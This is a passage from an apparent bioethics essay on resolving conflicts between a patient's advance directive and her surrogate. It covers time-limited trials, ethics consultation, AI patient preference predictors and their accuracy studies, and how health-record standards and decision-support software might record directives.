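When the prognosis is uncertain, doctors can propose a time-limited trial, in which they and the surrogate agree to use a treatment for a fixed period and continue it only if the patient has improved. *Admission to intensive care*, a review of decisions about very old patients, notes that this gives doctors time to make a better prognosis and families time to understand the situation and express the patient's wishes. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* stresses that everyone should agree on goals and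 stopping criteria beforehand, and that staff have to accept stopping as part of good care.

Clinicians and families often find it difficult to stop a treatment. The AMA's *Withholding or withdrawing life sustaining treatment* states that there is no ethical difference between not starting a treatment and stopping it, but acknowledges that the two may feel different. Bibler suggests setting a deadline, such as stopping if the kidneys have not improved within 24 hours, and telling the family in time for their rabbi to visit.

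A time-limited trial can show whether a treatment works, but not whether the patient authorized it. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* (Chang, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) proposed these trials as a way to reduce intensive care that prolongs suffering for little benefit. Disputes over such care are mainly about prognosis. If a surrogate and a doctor already agree that a ventilator would probably save the patient, and disagree only about whether her refusal binds them, two weeks on the ventilator will not resolve their disagreement.

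An ethics consultation can help with that kind of dispute. According to a 2001 report by the American Medical Association's ethics council, an ethics committee should first confirm that the doctor has a proper reason for objecting, such as a surrogate's decision that is clearly not what the patient would have chosen. The committee should generally mediate and leave treatment decisions to others. A consultant may notice that a doctor is reading a vague sentence too broadly, or that nobody has asked the surrogate where her information came from.

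Families have some reason to doubt that consultants are neutral. Fiester cites a study in which consultants typically deferred to clinicians who disagreed with surrogates. In the first five years of a Texas law on treatment that doctors consider inappropriate, committees agreed with the clinicians in 43 of the 47 disputes they heard. The clinicians may have been right in most of those disputes, but a surrogate could fairly ask for someone from outside the hospital to take part.

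If mediation fails and the surrogate still won't follow the patient's wishes, clinicians can seek to replace her or go to court. They seldom do either. In *Get Well Enough to Make the Right Decision for Themselves*, an Ontario study of care for people with serious mental illness, one clinician explained that staff rarely challenge a relative's role when the patient will be going home to live with that relative. Ruth does not live with her daughter but may still depend on her visits. The AMA's council recommends that a judge appoint a suitable surrogate and leave the treatment decision to that person. That works well when the existing surrogate is unfit, but if she is honest and the dispute is over what the directive means, her replacement will face the same question.

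### The man who wrote "if I am hopeless"

*Patient wishes, surrogate demands in conflict* (*Medical Ethics Advisor*, 1997) describes a case in which the surrogate wanted treatment stopped. The patient was a 53-year-old man with a gunshot wound to the head, apparently self-inflicted. He had been disabled for more than ten years, was bedridden, and constantly complained of pain. Doctors put him on a ventilator because his neck was swelling. They expected little brain damage and thought he would soon breathe without the machine.

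His wife showed them a directive, signed three months earlier, that named her as his agent. She demanded that they stop all emergency treatment and let him die. In the directive, he refused artificial life support, but he had added by hand "if I am hopeless". He also instructed his agent to ask whether a treatment would help him recover or merely prolong an inevitable death, and to act only after "a reasonable time for observation and diagnosis".

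The ethics committee met the family for nearly three hours. The wife said the wording was boilerplate, that her husband had actually written the directive years before, and that his wishes had since changed. The committee wondered how a bedridden man had got hold of a gun, and why the family had called an ambulance if they believed he wanted to die. It recommended continuing life support. The family rejected this, and the hospital arranged to transfer him after the weekend. He opened his eyes in the ambulance. When staff asked whether he wanted to be kept alive, he indicated that he did. He later came off the ventilator and went to a rehabilitation facility.

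The committee made the right decision on what it knew at the time. The patient had refused treatment only if he had no prospect of recovery, and his doctors thought his injury was reversible. His wife relied on the directive for her authority but dismissed its limits as boilerplate, though he had written the most important one by hand. The committee did not need to decide whether she was acting in bad faith, because even a sincere surrogate would have needed good evidence that he now wanted to refuse treatment despite a prospect of recovery. His suicide attempt may not have been such evidence, because it could have resulted from depression or untreated pain.

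The transfer was harder to justify because it gave the family a chance to find doctors who would do what the directive did not authorize. The delay probably protected him more than the committee's recommendation did, because it gave him time to wake up. His answer in the ambulance doesn't prove what he had wanted before the shooting, and he may not have had capacity so soon after waking from a brain injury. But his answer was more than enough reason to keep him on the ventilator while someone assessed him properly.

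### What Ruth's doctors should do

Ruth's doctors should begin by reading her form, examining her, and asking her daughter exactly what Ruth said last year. They should also try to involve Ruth. She cannot make this decision, but she may be able to show whether a mask or a needle frightens her. The nursing-home staff can describe what usually calms her.

In variant A, Ruth still recognizes her daughter. On the ordinary reading of "and", her refusal does not yet apply, so the doctors can weigh the benefits of a ventilator against its burdens. Pneumonia is treatable, Ruth was content before she became ill, and her daughter says Ruth wanted to try. Her age is a reason for caution. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* cites research in which only 26% of intensive care patients aged 80 and over had regained their earlier level of function after a year.

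A time-limited trial suits this case because the main uncertainty is medical. Before it begins, the doctors and the daughter should agree on what they hope to achieve, such as Ruth breathing unaided and being well enough to return to her nursing home. They should also agree on what would make them stop early, such as failing organs or distress that only deep sedation can control. The trial would last at most two weeks, with reviews every few days.

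Ruth's daughter should also know that the trial could change whether the refusal applies. If Ruth woke up and no longer recognized her, all three of the losses on the form might have occurred. The doctors could not conclude that immediately, because sedation and delirium can wear off and the form requires a lasting condition. But if the loss proved permanent while Ruth was still on the ventilator, her refusal would be a reason to stop.

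In variant B the refusal applies as written, so the decision depends on last year's conversation. If the doctors conclude from the daughter's account and Ruth's medical records that Ruth agreed, while she had capacity, to a ventilator for an illness like this, they should offer the trial. Otherwise they should follow the refusal. If the daughter and the doctors still disagree, the doctors should call the ethics service that day.

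Ruth's breathing may fail before the clinicians can read the form, call her former doctor, and hear her daughter out. The *Cruzan* reasoning about reversible mistakes then favors starting the ventilator, since they can stop it tomorrow if they learn that the refusal stands. That is a good reason to treat her for the hours those steps take. They should write in her chart that the treatment is provisional and what they are waiting to learn.

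The irreversibility of death does not justify two weeks of treatment once the doctors know that the refusal applies and that Ruth never withdrew it. Following a refusal of life-sustaining treatment usually leads to death. If that were enough to override a refusal, doctors could override any such refusal, even from a patient who was awake and refusing in person. Starting treatment is also only partly reversible, because the doctors can remove the tube but can't undo the days Ruth would have spent frightened or sedated with it in her throat. If the treatment succeeded, it would return her to the condition in which she had said she did not want it.

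The doctors could follow Ruth's refusal and still treat her. Burkle and colleagues point out that patients who refuse resuscitation and intubation may still want antibiotics and other intensive care. Ruth refused ventilation on her form, but she can have antibiotics, oxygen, and medicine for breathlessness while her daughter sits with her. The doctors should tell her daughter that they are following Ruth's decision, and that they are not asking her to agree to her mother's death.

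## Can an AI system predict what the patient would want?

Ruth's doctors have her form and her daughter's account of a conversation, but they may still be unsure what Ruth would want. Bioethicists have suggested since 2007 that an algorithm could help by predicting the preferences of patients who can no longer state them. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 years later nobody had adopted such a tool in clinical practice. Meanwhile, the proposals have become more ambitious, and researchers have begun to test some of them.

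### How the predictors work

The original design, the patient preference predictor (PPP), uses data about other people. Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate how the answers vary with those characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, doctors would enter her characteristics and her medical situation, and the model would return the probability that someone like her would want the treatment.

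*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes several ways that Rid and Wendler considered using a prediction of the patient's preferences. Doctors and relatives could treat it as an aid to discussion. It could also be a weak default, followed unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, followed unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

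The first version to use machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to train three models to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart or breathing stopped. The simplest used demographic facts. A clinical model used information a hospital would probably have in its electronic records. A personalized model added information about what each person cared about, such as not being a burden or not dying alone.

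The personalized patient preference predictor (P4) would go further and learn from the patient's own words. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots. This means training the model further on the patient's emails, blog posts, health records, conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, so that its output reflects that text. Developers could give medically relevant text more influence by repeating it more often during training.

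Doctors would then describe the medical situation to the P4 and ask what the patient would want. It would predict which treatment she would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she was and how strongly she felt about each. In predicting how she would want others to decide, it would in effect predict how much leeway she would give them. But even an accurate prediction that Ruth would have given her daughter leeway would not be permission from Ruth.

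The P4 is still hypothetical. Earp and colleagues point to a language model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which gave answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his own. That is encouraging, but Dennett had published a great deal on the subjects he was asked about, and few patients have written much about ventilators. To fill this gap, Earp and colleagues suggest questionnaires, interviews and choice experiments, in which people reveal what they value by choosing between options with trade-offs.

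### How accurate are they?

The best Swiss model predicted people's answers correctly 70.6% of the time. Starke's team measured this by dividing the sample into fifths, training the model on four and testing it on the other, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test. All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the best model's accuracy was also slightly above the 68% that surrogates averaged in the older studies.

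Comparing a model with partners is fairer than comparing it with an average from other studies, because the partners answered the same question about some of the same people. Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode in which an AI researcher and a physician discuss the study, reports that about 800 participants had partners and that the partners were about 58% accurate.

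That 58% depends on how one counts partners who admitted that they did not know. Meier and colleagues studied 667 respondents from the same Swiss survey and counted "no idea" separately from wrong answers. They found that 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner wanted CPR. If about 58% were right and 27% were wrong, the remaining 15% had no idea, and those who answered were right about 68% of the time. This is only a rough estimate because the two analyses used somewhat different samples, but it suggests that much of the model's advantage came from cases where the partner did not guess. In such cases, a doctor may be better off knowing that the partner is unsure than relying on a model that always gives an answer.

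The models also need to be more accurate than simply predicting that everyone wants CPR, which would have been right for 63.3% of people in Meier and colleagues' sample. If the share who wanted CPR was similar among all 1,811 participants, the best model was about seven percentage points more accurate than this rule. The podcast's hosts recall the demographic model's accuracy only as "above 60%", which may be no improvement.

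The question also differed from Ruth's case because it was about whether people would want CPR *in their current state of health*, which 85% of Meier and colleagues' respondents described as good or better. A model that predicts those answers well could still be useless for predicting what the same people would want if they had dementia.

Language models have reached similar accuracy on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested whether GPT-4 could infer a patient's preferences from a sample of her choices. It predicted further choices with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then leveled off.

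Cheng calls this comparable to the accuracy of surrogates, but the comparison is loose. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, apparently an earlier report on the same project, describes 50 synthetic patients whose data researchers derived from real patients' choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions comparing two treatments that differed in expected survival, long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Synthetic patients have no family members who could try to predict their answers, and choosing between two cancer drugs is unlike deciding whether to keep someone alive.

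Nolan, Balch and colleagues, in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, tested language models on scenarios about 50 invented patients who had lost capacity and needed an urgent decision in critical care. They wrote five profiles of each patient's values, in formats that included numerical rankings, written questionnaires and short narratives. The models had to identify the treatment in question and recommend whether to give it. They identified the treatment correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios. Three experts rated the recommendations on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The models did best with short free-text narratives.

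These ratings show that a language model can produce advice that experts find fairly consistent with a description of someone's values. They do not measure accuracy, because the invented patients had no preferences beyond what the researchers had written. They also don't show whether a description is true to the patient, which is usually the main problem in a dispute like Ruth's. Still, the free-text result suggests that a patient may help a model more by writing a paragraph about what matters to her than by ranking her values from one to ten.

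*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), the smallest study, included four workshops with 15 people aged 40 and over who had a life-limiting illness or knew someone close who did. Each participant entered their preferences into ACPAgent, a prototype built on GPT-4o, and trained it to act as their proxy. They then considered five situations in which they might need CPR, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants agreed with ACPAgent 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions if everyone answered every question.

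No participant's spouse tried to answer the same five questions, so the study does not show that ACPAgent would do better than a spouse. The participants had also just told the system what they wanted, and some of the scenarios were probably easy, since most people would want CPR during a treatable infection. One scenario involved relatives who disagreed about a patient whose earlier wishes were unclear, but no participant had to decide whether ACPAgent should override a directive she had signed.

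GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and current ones would probably do better on the same tests. But even a more capable model can't infer a preference that the patient never gave any sign of.

### What a hypothetical answer can show

Tests of predictors, like the studies of surrogates, rely on what people with capacity say about imagined situations. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related research, points out that there is no right answer to check against once a patient has lost capacity. Asking patients who recover only partly solves this, because they know how their treatment turned out.

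*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) accepts this but replies that it applies to every way of working out what an incapacitated patient would want, including asking her family. The paper recommends giving surrogates and predictors the same scenarios and comparing the results. Where possible, it would also compare predictions made from earlier data with what patients say shortly before they lose capacity. That would be a much better test than any so far, because the patients would be ill and facing a decision that might soon be real.

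A predictor that does well on hypothetical questions could still be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, which limits predictions by both people and AI. If a predictor reproduces a patient's earlier yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, but 30% of patients have since changed their minds, it will match the patient's current wish in 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 66% of cases. Newer data would help if the patient had written about her change of mind, but many people with dementia write less and less.

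People also misjudge what they will want when they are ill. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that a "successful" algorithm would mirror such mistakes. This is Dresser's objection to directives, and it applies at least as strongly to predictors. Someone who doubts that healthy people can judge life with dementia has no reason to trust a predictor that has learned to copy their judgments.

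### Evidence about other people

The philosophical objection to the PPP is that it would base decisions for one person on what others prefer. Two critics, Sharadin and John, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than an accurate prediction from population data. On a strong version of this view, a decision should depend only on reasons, values and evidence that the patient considered or would have considered. Population data would rarely meet that standard, since hardly anyone refuses a ventilator because most women of her age would.

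Earp and colleagues illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A PPP might indicate that most young women like her would not want it, but her own writing might show that she would.

A defender of the PPP can say that surrogates rely on generalizations too. A son who guesses that his father would refuse dialysis may be thinking mostly about what men of that generation are like. And if statistics help doctors judge whether a patient will survive, it may seem odd to forbid using them to judge what she wants. But a preference, unlike a prognosis, matters partly because the patient is entitled to differ from people like her, and a population model is most likely to be wrong about someone who does. This is a good reason not to let a PPP settle a decision, though it does not show that a family with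 nothing else to go on should refuse to look at one.

The P4 is meant to answer this objection, but training a model on personal data does not guarantee that its predictions depend on that data. In the Swiss study, according to the podcast, demographic facts such as age and sex influenced predictions more than people's stated values or medical histories did. A family could be told that a prediction for an elderly woman was "personalized" when it was based mainly on her age and sex.

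### Predictions without reasons

A related complaint is that a predictor does not capture the patient's reasons for her preferences. Before the Swiss study appeared, Starke and Ralf Jox had argued that respecting a patient means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, and that this requires the kind of knowledge people gain through a relationship.

Earp and colleagues reply that families can respect a wish without understanding it. If a grandfather would not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they can't explain it. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to assess. It might cite a 1990 email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

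The reply about Grandpa works when the wish is clear and covers the situation, but less well when people disagree about what a directive means. Whether Ruth's contentment is an exception to her refusal depends on her reasons for refusing, which a bare prediction that she would accept a ventilator does not reveal. The email example has a different weakness, because language models sometimes invent plausible details. The family would need to find and read the email before giving it any weight, and they might not need the prediction after that.

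### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns that last point into a general argument:

1. The patient's digital records either contain evidence of what she would want in this situation or they do not.
2. If they do, people can examine the evidence directly, along with its date and context, so the P4 is unnecessary.
3. If they do not, the P4 falls back on patterns from its general training, so it is unhelpful and may mislead people into thinking the answer came from her.

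Marchegiani imagines Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash and has left no directive. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralyzed people was a sin, and she often repeated this. More recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears in them most often. Giving private conversations more weight would not help, because she expressed both views in private.

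Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever in place of the P4. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the original. Doctors and relatives would then decide what the statements meant.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a patient's records contain hundreds of weak clues that together favor one answer, though none would persuade anyone alone. People who know someone well often judge from clues like these, and a model might too. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a language model with access to interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani replies that the researchers put the interviews into the model's instructions and did not fine-tune it. That is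 a fair criticism of the study as evidence for fine-tuning, but a predictor could use the same method, at least with a selection of the patient's records.

The argument's more persuasive point is that nobody can currently trace a fine-tuned model's answer to the messages that produced it. Even if the model had combined many weak clues correctly, a doctor could not tell its answer from a guess based on the general public's preferences.

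Retrieval also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's example of a search result, Alice's registration as an organ donor appears under evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" appears under evidence for it. But many donors would want life support if they might recover, and many religious people would refuse it. Showing the original words at least lets a relative object to how the system has sorted them. Marchegiani acknowledges that it also exposes more of the patient's private life, which may include things she had hidden from the relatives reading it.

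A retriever seems more useful than a P4 for a dispute like Ruth's. If Ruth had messaged her sister last March about the neighbor who came home from intensive care, a retriever could find that message, which might confirm or contradict the daughter's account. A prediction could only make the account seem more or less likely.

### Who wants a predictor, and should it ever outrank the family?

Hubbard and Greenblum argue that AI should take precedence over family, not just advise. As Funer and Hempeler describe the proposal, an "autonomy algorithm" that performed well enough would have authority to decide, ahead of relatives, for a patient with no legally authorized surrogate. The proposal builds on work by Lamanna and Byrne, who suggested using health records and social media to estimate whether a patient would consent to a treatment.

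The proposal is somewhat persuasive when a relative's only claim to decide is that they know the patient best, because the same reasoning would favor a program that predicted her wishes more accurately. Hubbard and Greenblum can also point out that an algorithm does not grieve, inherit, or have to live with the decision.

But accuracy is only one source of relatives' authority. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which most patients preferred their loved ones to make treatment decisions for them, and this preference was especially strong among African Americans. Letting an algorithm overrule the family would go against those patients' wishes about who should decide, even if it correctly predicted the treatment they wanted. And the argument does not apply to Ruth, who appointed her daughter.

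The accuracy figures would not support it yet either. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues, quoted by Earp and colleagues, say that a P4 used to question surrogates' judgments or resolve disputes among them should "demonstrably exceed" surrogates' performance. A difference of two or three percentage points between figures from different studies falls well short of that standard.

Patients seem more open to a predictor that advises than to one that decides. Funer and Hempeler cite research suggesting that many would endorse using a PPP as part of the process, which they could do while still wanting relatives to decide. Experienced surrogates similarly told interviewers that the idea was good but that surrogates should control how doctors used it. People in the ACPAgent workshops imagined several roles for an AI system, including an educational tool, an advocate that could defend their wishes,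 and a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and a person in that position might reasonably want more from an AI system than Ruth would.

Surrogates may not find a prediction comforting. Bioethics Today describes a family who do not think dialysis would benefit their mother, while an algorithm trained partly on her old Facebook posts recommends it. They have watched her decline since she wrote those posts, and they know she liked to seem happy to her friends. They have to decide whether to trust their own judgment or the algorithm's recommendation. Earp and colleagues hope a P4 would relieve surrogates by making them feel less alone with the decision. It might do so when its prediction agrees with their own view.

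Whether others should consult a predictor is also something a patient may have a preference about. A P4 might be able to predict this preference, but it would be better to ask her while she can still answer.

### When the patient has left a directive

Most of these proposals are for patients who left no usable directive. Neither S nor Alice had one. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments on both sides, likewise begins with people who never wrote a directive or whose directive does not cover the situation. Earp and colleagues come closer to the conflict case when they suggest that a P4 could draw on data from the patient's last weeks or months, while a directive may be many years old. But they decline to pursue the possibility, raised by a critic's argument, of disregarding directives as unreliable.

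Funer and Hempeler argue that a directive should rank above a prediction because directives are, in Buchanan and Brock's words, "performative, not merely evidentiary". Ruth's signed form is a decision, as Dworkin would also say, while a prediction can only be evidence of what she would decide. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports that the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anesthesia and intensive care, warned that the digital traces and recorded conversations predictors use do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

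A prediction can become the patient's own decision if she adopts it. Some commentators on the P4 suggest using it to draft a directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she can correct anything it got wrong about her and approve the result. That would avoid much of the debate about autonomy, because she would make the final decision.

### Combining a directive, a surrogate and a predictor

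Even if a prediction is only evidence, it may seem that enough evidence should outweigh an advance directive. A calculation with assumed numbers shows how that could happen.

In the earlier calculation, the doctors were 80% confident that Ruth's directive stated what she would want now, but her daughter, who is right 68% of the time, disagreed. The chance that the directive was right and the daughter wrong was 0.256, and the chance of the reverse was 0.136, so the doctors' confidence in the directive fell to about 65%.

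Now a predictor that is right 70% of the time agrees with the daughter. If the directive is right, the predictor must be wrong as well, so the first figure becomes 0.256 × 0.30 = 0.077. If the directive is wrong, the predictor is right, so the second becomes 0.136 × 0.70 = 0.095. Confidence in the directive drops to about 45%, which makes it slightly more likely than not that Ruth would want something else, even though the daughter and the predictor are each less reliable than the directive.

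The result depends heavily on how confident the doctors were in the directive at the start. If they had been 90% confident, they would still be about 64% confident after considering both the daughter's view and the prediction. The calculation also assumes that the daughter's errors and the predictor's are independent, meaning that if one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong.

That assumption would often fail. One version of the P4 would include answers from surrogates and others close to the patient in its data. If the predictor learned about Ruth only from her daughter, its agreement with the daughter would add no evidence, and the doctors' confidence in the directive should stay at 65%. In an intermediate case, the predictor might still be right 70% of the time overall but wrong in 60% of the cases in which the daughter is wrong. It must then be right in about 84% of the cases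 in which she is right. The two figures become 0.256 × 0.60 = 0.154 and 0.136 × 0.84 = 0.114, which leaves the doctors about 57% confident in the directive.

| What the doctors have | Confidence that the directive states Ruth's present wish |
|---|---|
| The directive alone | 80% |
| The daughter disagrees with the directive | 65% |
| An independent predictor agrees with the daughter | 45% |
| A predictor that shares many of her errors agrees with her | 57% |
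| A predictor that only repeats her account agrees with her | 65% |
| An independent predictor agrees with the directive | 81% |

The calculation also assumes that each source is as likely to miss a wish for treatment as a refusal. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone may be right 70% of the time, but its "yes" for Ruth is no evidence of what she wanted, because it would have produced the same answer whatever she wanted. Doctors would need to know how often a predictor is right about people who refuse, which they can't learn from a single accuracy figure.

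A population predictor might well agree with Ruth's form, because nearly everyone in the Swiss survey wanted to forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain capacity. If it did, the doctors' confidence would return to about 81%. But a treatable pneumonia is different enough from the survey's question that they should not rely heavily on the prediction.

Even if confidence fell to 45%, the daughter would gain no new power to decide, because the number is only an estimate of what Ruth would want. Under the 2023 act, Ruth can revoke her refusal with a later instruction, but a probability that she would now give one does not revoke it. Similarly, if a patient with capacity refused a ventilator in person and a program gave a 55% chance that she would accept one on reflection, her doctors might ask whether she was sure, but they would not intubate her.

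Ruth's doctors can't ask her, so the prediction has some use as a warning that her form may be out of date. It gives them a reason to look harder for evidence that she changed her mind while she had capacity. They could call her former doctor, ask her friends, and search her messages if she permitted that. If Ruth had given her daughter leeway, the daughter could consider the prediction when deciding how to use that leeway. If the instruction did not apply, as in variant A, the prediction could help with substituted judgment. In variant B, without leeway or evidence of a later instruction, the doctors would still have a signed refusal that covers her condition.

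## How should a decision-support system handle a directive and a surrogate that disagree?

Ruth's doctors will probably read about this dispute on a screen before they discuss it with anyone. Decision-support software would be safer if it showed her form, her daughter's account and any prediction separately instead of combining them into a single answer. It would also be safer if it took the doctors through the legal questions in order and showed which unanswered question could change Ruth's treatment.

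### What the system should store

If Ruth's record contains only the entry "wants ventilator", readers can't tell whether she signed that statement, her daughter reported it, or a program inferred it. A system needs a separate record for each source, with the same fields in each. The table shows what those records might contain for Ruth, including an imagined prediction.

| Field | Signed refusal | Last year's conversation | Daughter's request | Prediction |
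|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Ruth | Ruth, according to her daughter | Her daughter | Nobody; a program produced it |
| When | Eight years ago | Last year, exact date unknown | Today | Today, from older data |
| Ruth's capacity then | Presumed | Unknown | Lacking for this decision | Varies with the age of the data |
| Condition | A lasting condition with three losses | Unclear | Pneumonia, with dementia | Whatever staff entered |
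| Treatment | Ventilation | Ventilation | Ventilation for two weeks | Ventilation |
| Leeway | Box left blank | None reported | Cannot grant it to herself | Cannot grant it |
| Kind of source | Document | One witness's report | Surrogate's decision | Estimate |

The system has to accept "unknown" as an answer. If a nurse doesn't know whether Ruth had capacity last year but must choose yes or no, later readers may mistake her guess for a clinical finding.

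The system should record who spoke in a reported conversation and who reported it. It should also record when the conversation took place and when it was reported, because a report the daughter made before Ruth fell ill would be more credible than one she first made at the bedside. Staff should enter the daughter's own words before anyone summarizes them. "She said she might put up with it for a couple of weeks" could be a direction or a passing thought, and a summary such as "patient agrees to ventilation" hides that doubt.

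The system should also record how Ruth behaves now and who observed it. Her pleasure in company or her attempts to pull off a mask bear on her best interests, though they are not instructions. The system should link the records to one another so that, if a predictor's information about Ruth came from her daughter, the doctors can see that its agreement with the daughter adds no evidence.

### What health-record standards can hold

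HL7, a standards organization, publishes FHIR, a format that lets different hospitals' systems exchange health data. The PACIO Project, a collaboration on sharing data with nursing homes and other providers of care after a hospital stay, has adapted FHIR for advance directives. The official version is HL7's *PACIO Advance Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide* (2024). A second version, HL7's *PACIO Advance Healthcare Directive Interoperability Implementation Guide*, was still a draft in late 2026.

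The HL7 draft covers the directive fairly well, with fields for the patient's capacity, the conditions under which a preference applies, the state whose form she used, an expiration date, and whether she has revoked the document. When a patient replaces a directive, the old version stays on file and the system marks it "superseded", so doctors can see what she used to want and when it changed. HL7 notes that hospitals share most directives as scanned images. A hospital that has only a scan can still follow the draft, which requires the original form and lets hospitals add coded data gradually.

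The draft has much less support for recording the surrogate's side. HL7 has postponed the two record types planned for instructions that a patient or agent gives during a hospital stay, one for what staff should do and one for what they should not do. The daughter's account of last year's conversation has no obvious place either. The draft has a field for the source of a piece of information, but HL7 limits it to the patient's own health care providers. A hospital could put the account in a free-text note, where the next hospital's software might not find it.

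HL7 includes a code for a patient's consent to let an agent "deviate from stated goals, preferences and priorities". But Find-A-Code's *Consent for healthcare agent to deviate from stated goals, preferences and priorities* lists the value as narrative text, so a program can find the entry but must interpret the text to determine whether the patient consented.

HL7's example file for an invented patient, Betsy Smith-Johnson, shows how coded data can omit parts of a patient's written instructions. Betsy makes her son's power as agent "expressly subject to, and limited by," her own choices, but also accepts that he "may reconsider" her treatment choices in light of new medical information. She also asks that she not be able to override her preferences if she becomes incompetent. The coded version of her son's appointment lists treatments such as intubation and tube feeding but has no entry for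 the leeway she gave him. It also cites Michigan law, although Betsy lives in Texas, and is dated almost eight months before her signature. The state and date may be mistakes in a made-up record, but a program that relied on the coded data could apply the wrong state's law and miss her son's permission to reconsider her choices.

The conditions under which a preference applies cause similar trouble. One of Betsy's care plans covers "Permanent, severe brain damage and I am unable to recognize my family and friends". The example stores this as one phrase, so software could not check the two parts separately. Ruth's form joins three losses with "and", so whether her refusal applies depends on checking each one.

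Partial changes are also hard to represent. The draft's status labels, such as "revoked", apply to a whole document, but under the 2023 act a later instruction cancels an earlier one only where they conflict. If Ruth told her doctor last year that she would accept a ventilator for pneumonia, the rest of her form would still be in force. She can no longer sign an amended version, so the system would need to attach a note to the line she changed.

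A more basic problem with the draft is that HL7 calls a directive guidance and writes that there are "no consequences for failure to follow the patient's directives". That is wrong in a state with the 2023 act, where a patient or her estate can sue a clinician who intentionally violates the duty to comply with her instruction. A developer who took the description literally might present Ruth's refusal as a mere preference.

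### Can software find the directive?

Electronic records often contain little advance care planning information. *Low rates of structured advance care planning documentation in electronic health records* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) examined 187,316 outpatient encounters with patients aged 65 and over at Stanford between 2012 and 2020, and found that only 4.2% had this information in a standard location outside free text. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* reports that in emergency departments, the electronic records of most patients at higher risk of dying showed no living will, appointed decision-maker or portable medical order. Some of their families may have had paper copies. When a system finds no directive, it should therefore show "no directive found" rather than "patient has no directive".

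Staff can also filter out valid instructions. *Using the Electronic Health Record Patient Portal to Collect Advance Directives* describes a health system whose records staff reject directives sent through its patient portal unless they are complete, signed, dated, and witnessed or notarized. This check is sensible for the appointment of an agent, but under the 2023 act a treatment instruction needs no witness and can be spoken. A hospital in a state that has adopted the act should therefore not discard an unwitnessed refusal of treatment.

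Language models can search the free-text notes that older software handles badly. In *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information*, Ekbote, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) used a model called Mistral 24.07 to extract four things from a hundred notes about patients' goals of care. They compared its answers with nurses' answers by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the closest match. The model scored 0.81 on orders about life-sustaining treatment, 0.78 on completed documents and 0.77 on the patient's priorities, but only 0.61 on who should decide for the patient. A hospital doctor who did not know which answers were the model's rated the answers for 20 notes on a five-point scale, giving the model an average of 3 and the nurses 4.

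That model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The measure is a poor guide to safety, though, because "her son decides" and "her daughter decides" are similar sentences that name different decision-makers. The researchers also used only one note per patient, so they could not test whether a model can tell which of two conflicting notes is current, as Ruth's doctors would need it to. Ekbote and colleagues suggest linking each extracted item to the original note or scan, which would let a doctor catch a mistake if she has time to check the source.

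### An ordered procedure

Once the sources are in separate records, software can take clinicians through the questions below. "PEOPLE" marks a point where the software must stop and a person must judge.

For the place where doctors are treating the patient, a decision-support system should have settings for whether an applicable instruction binds the surrogate; who, if anyone, may approve a departure from it; and who may decide if the patient appointed nobody. For the place where the patient made the directive, it should have a setting for what the law there required for a valid document.

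0. EMERGENCY
   If delay risks death or serious harm:
     show any medical order and any instruction that may apply.
     PEOPLE: clinicians choose provisional care.
     Continue with step 1 while they treat her.

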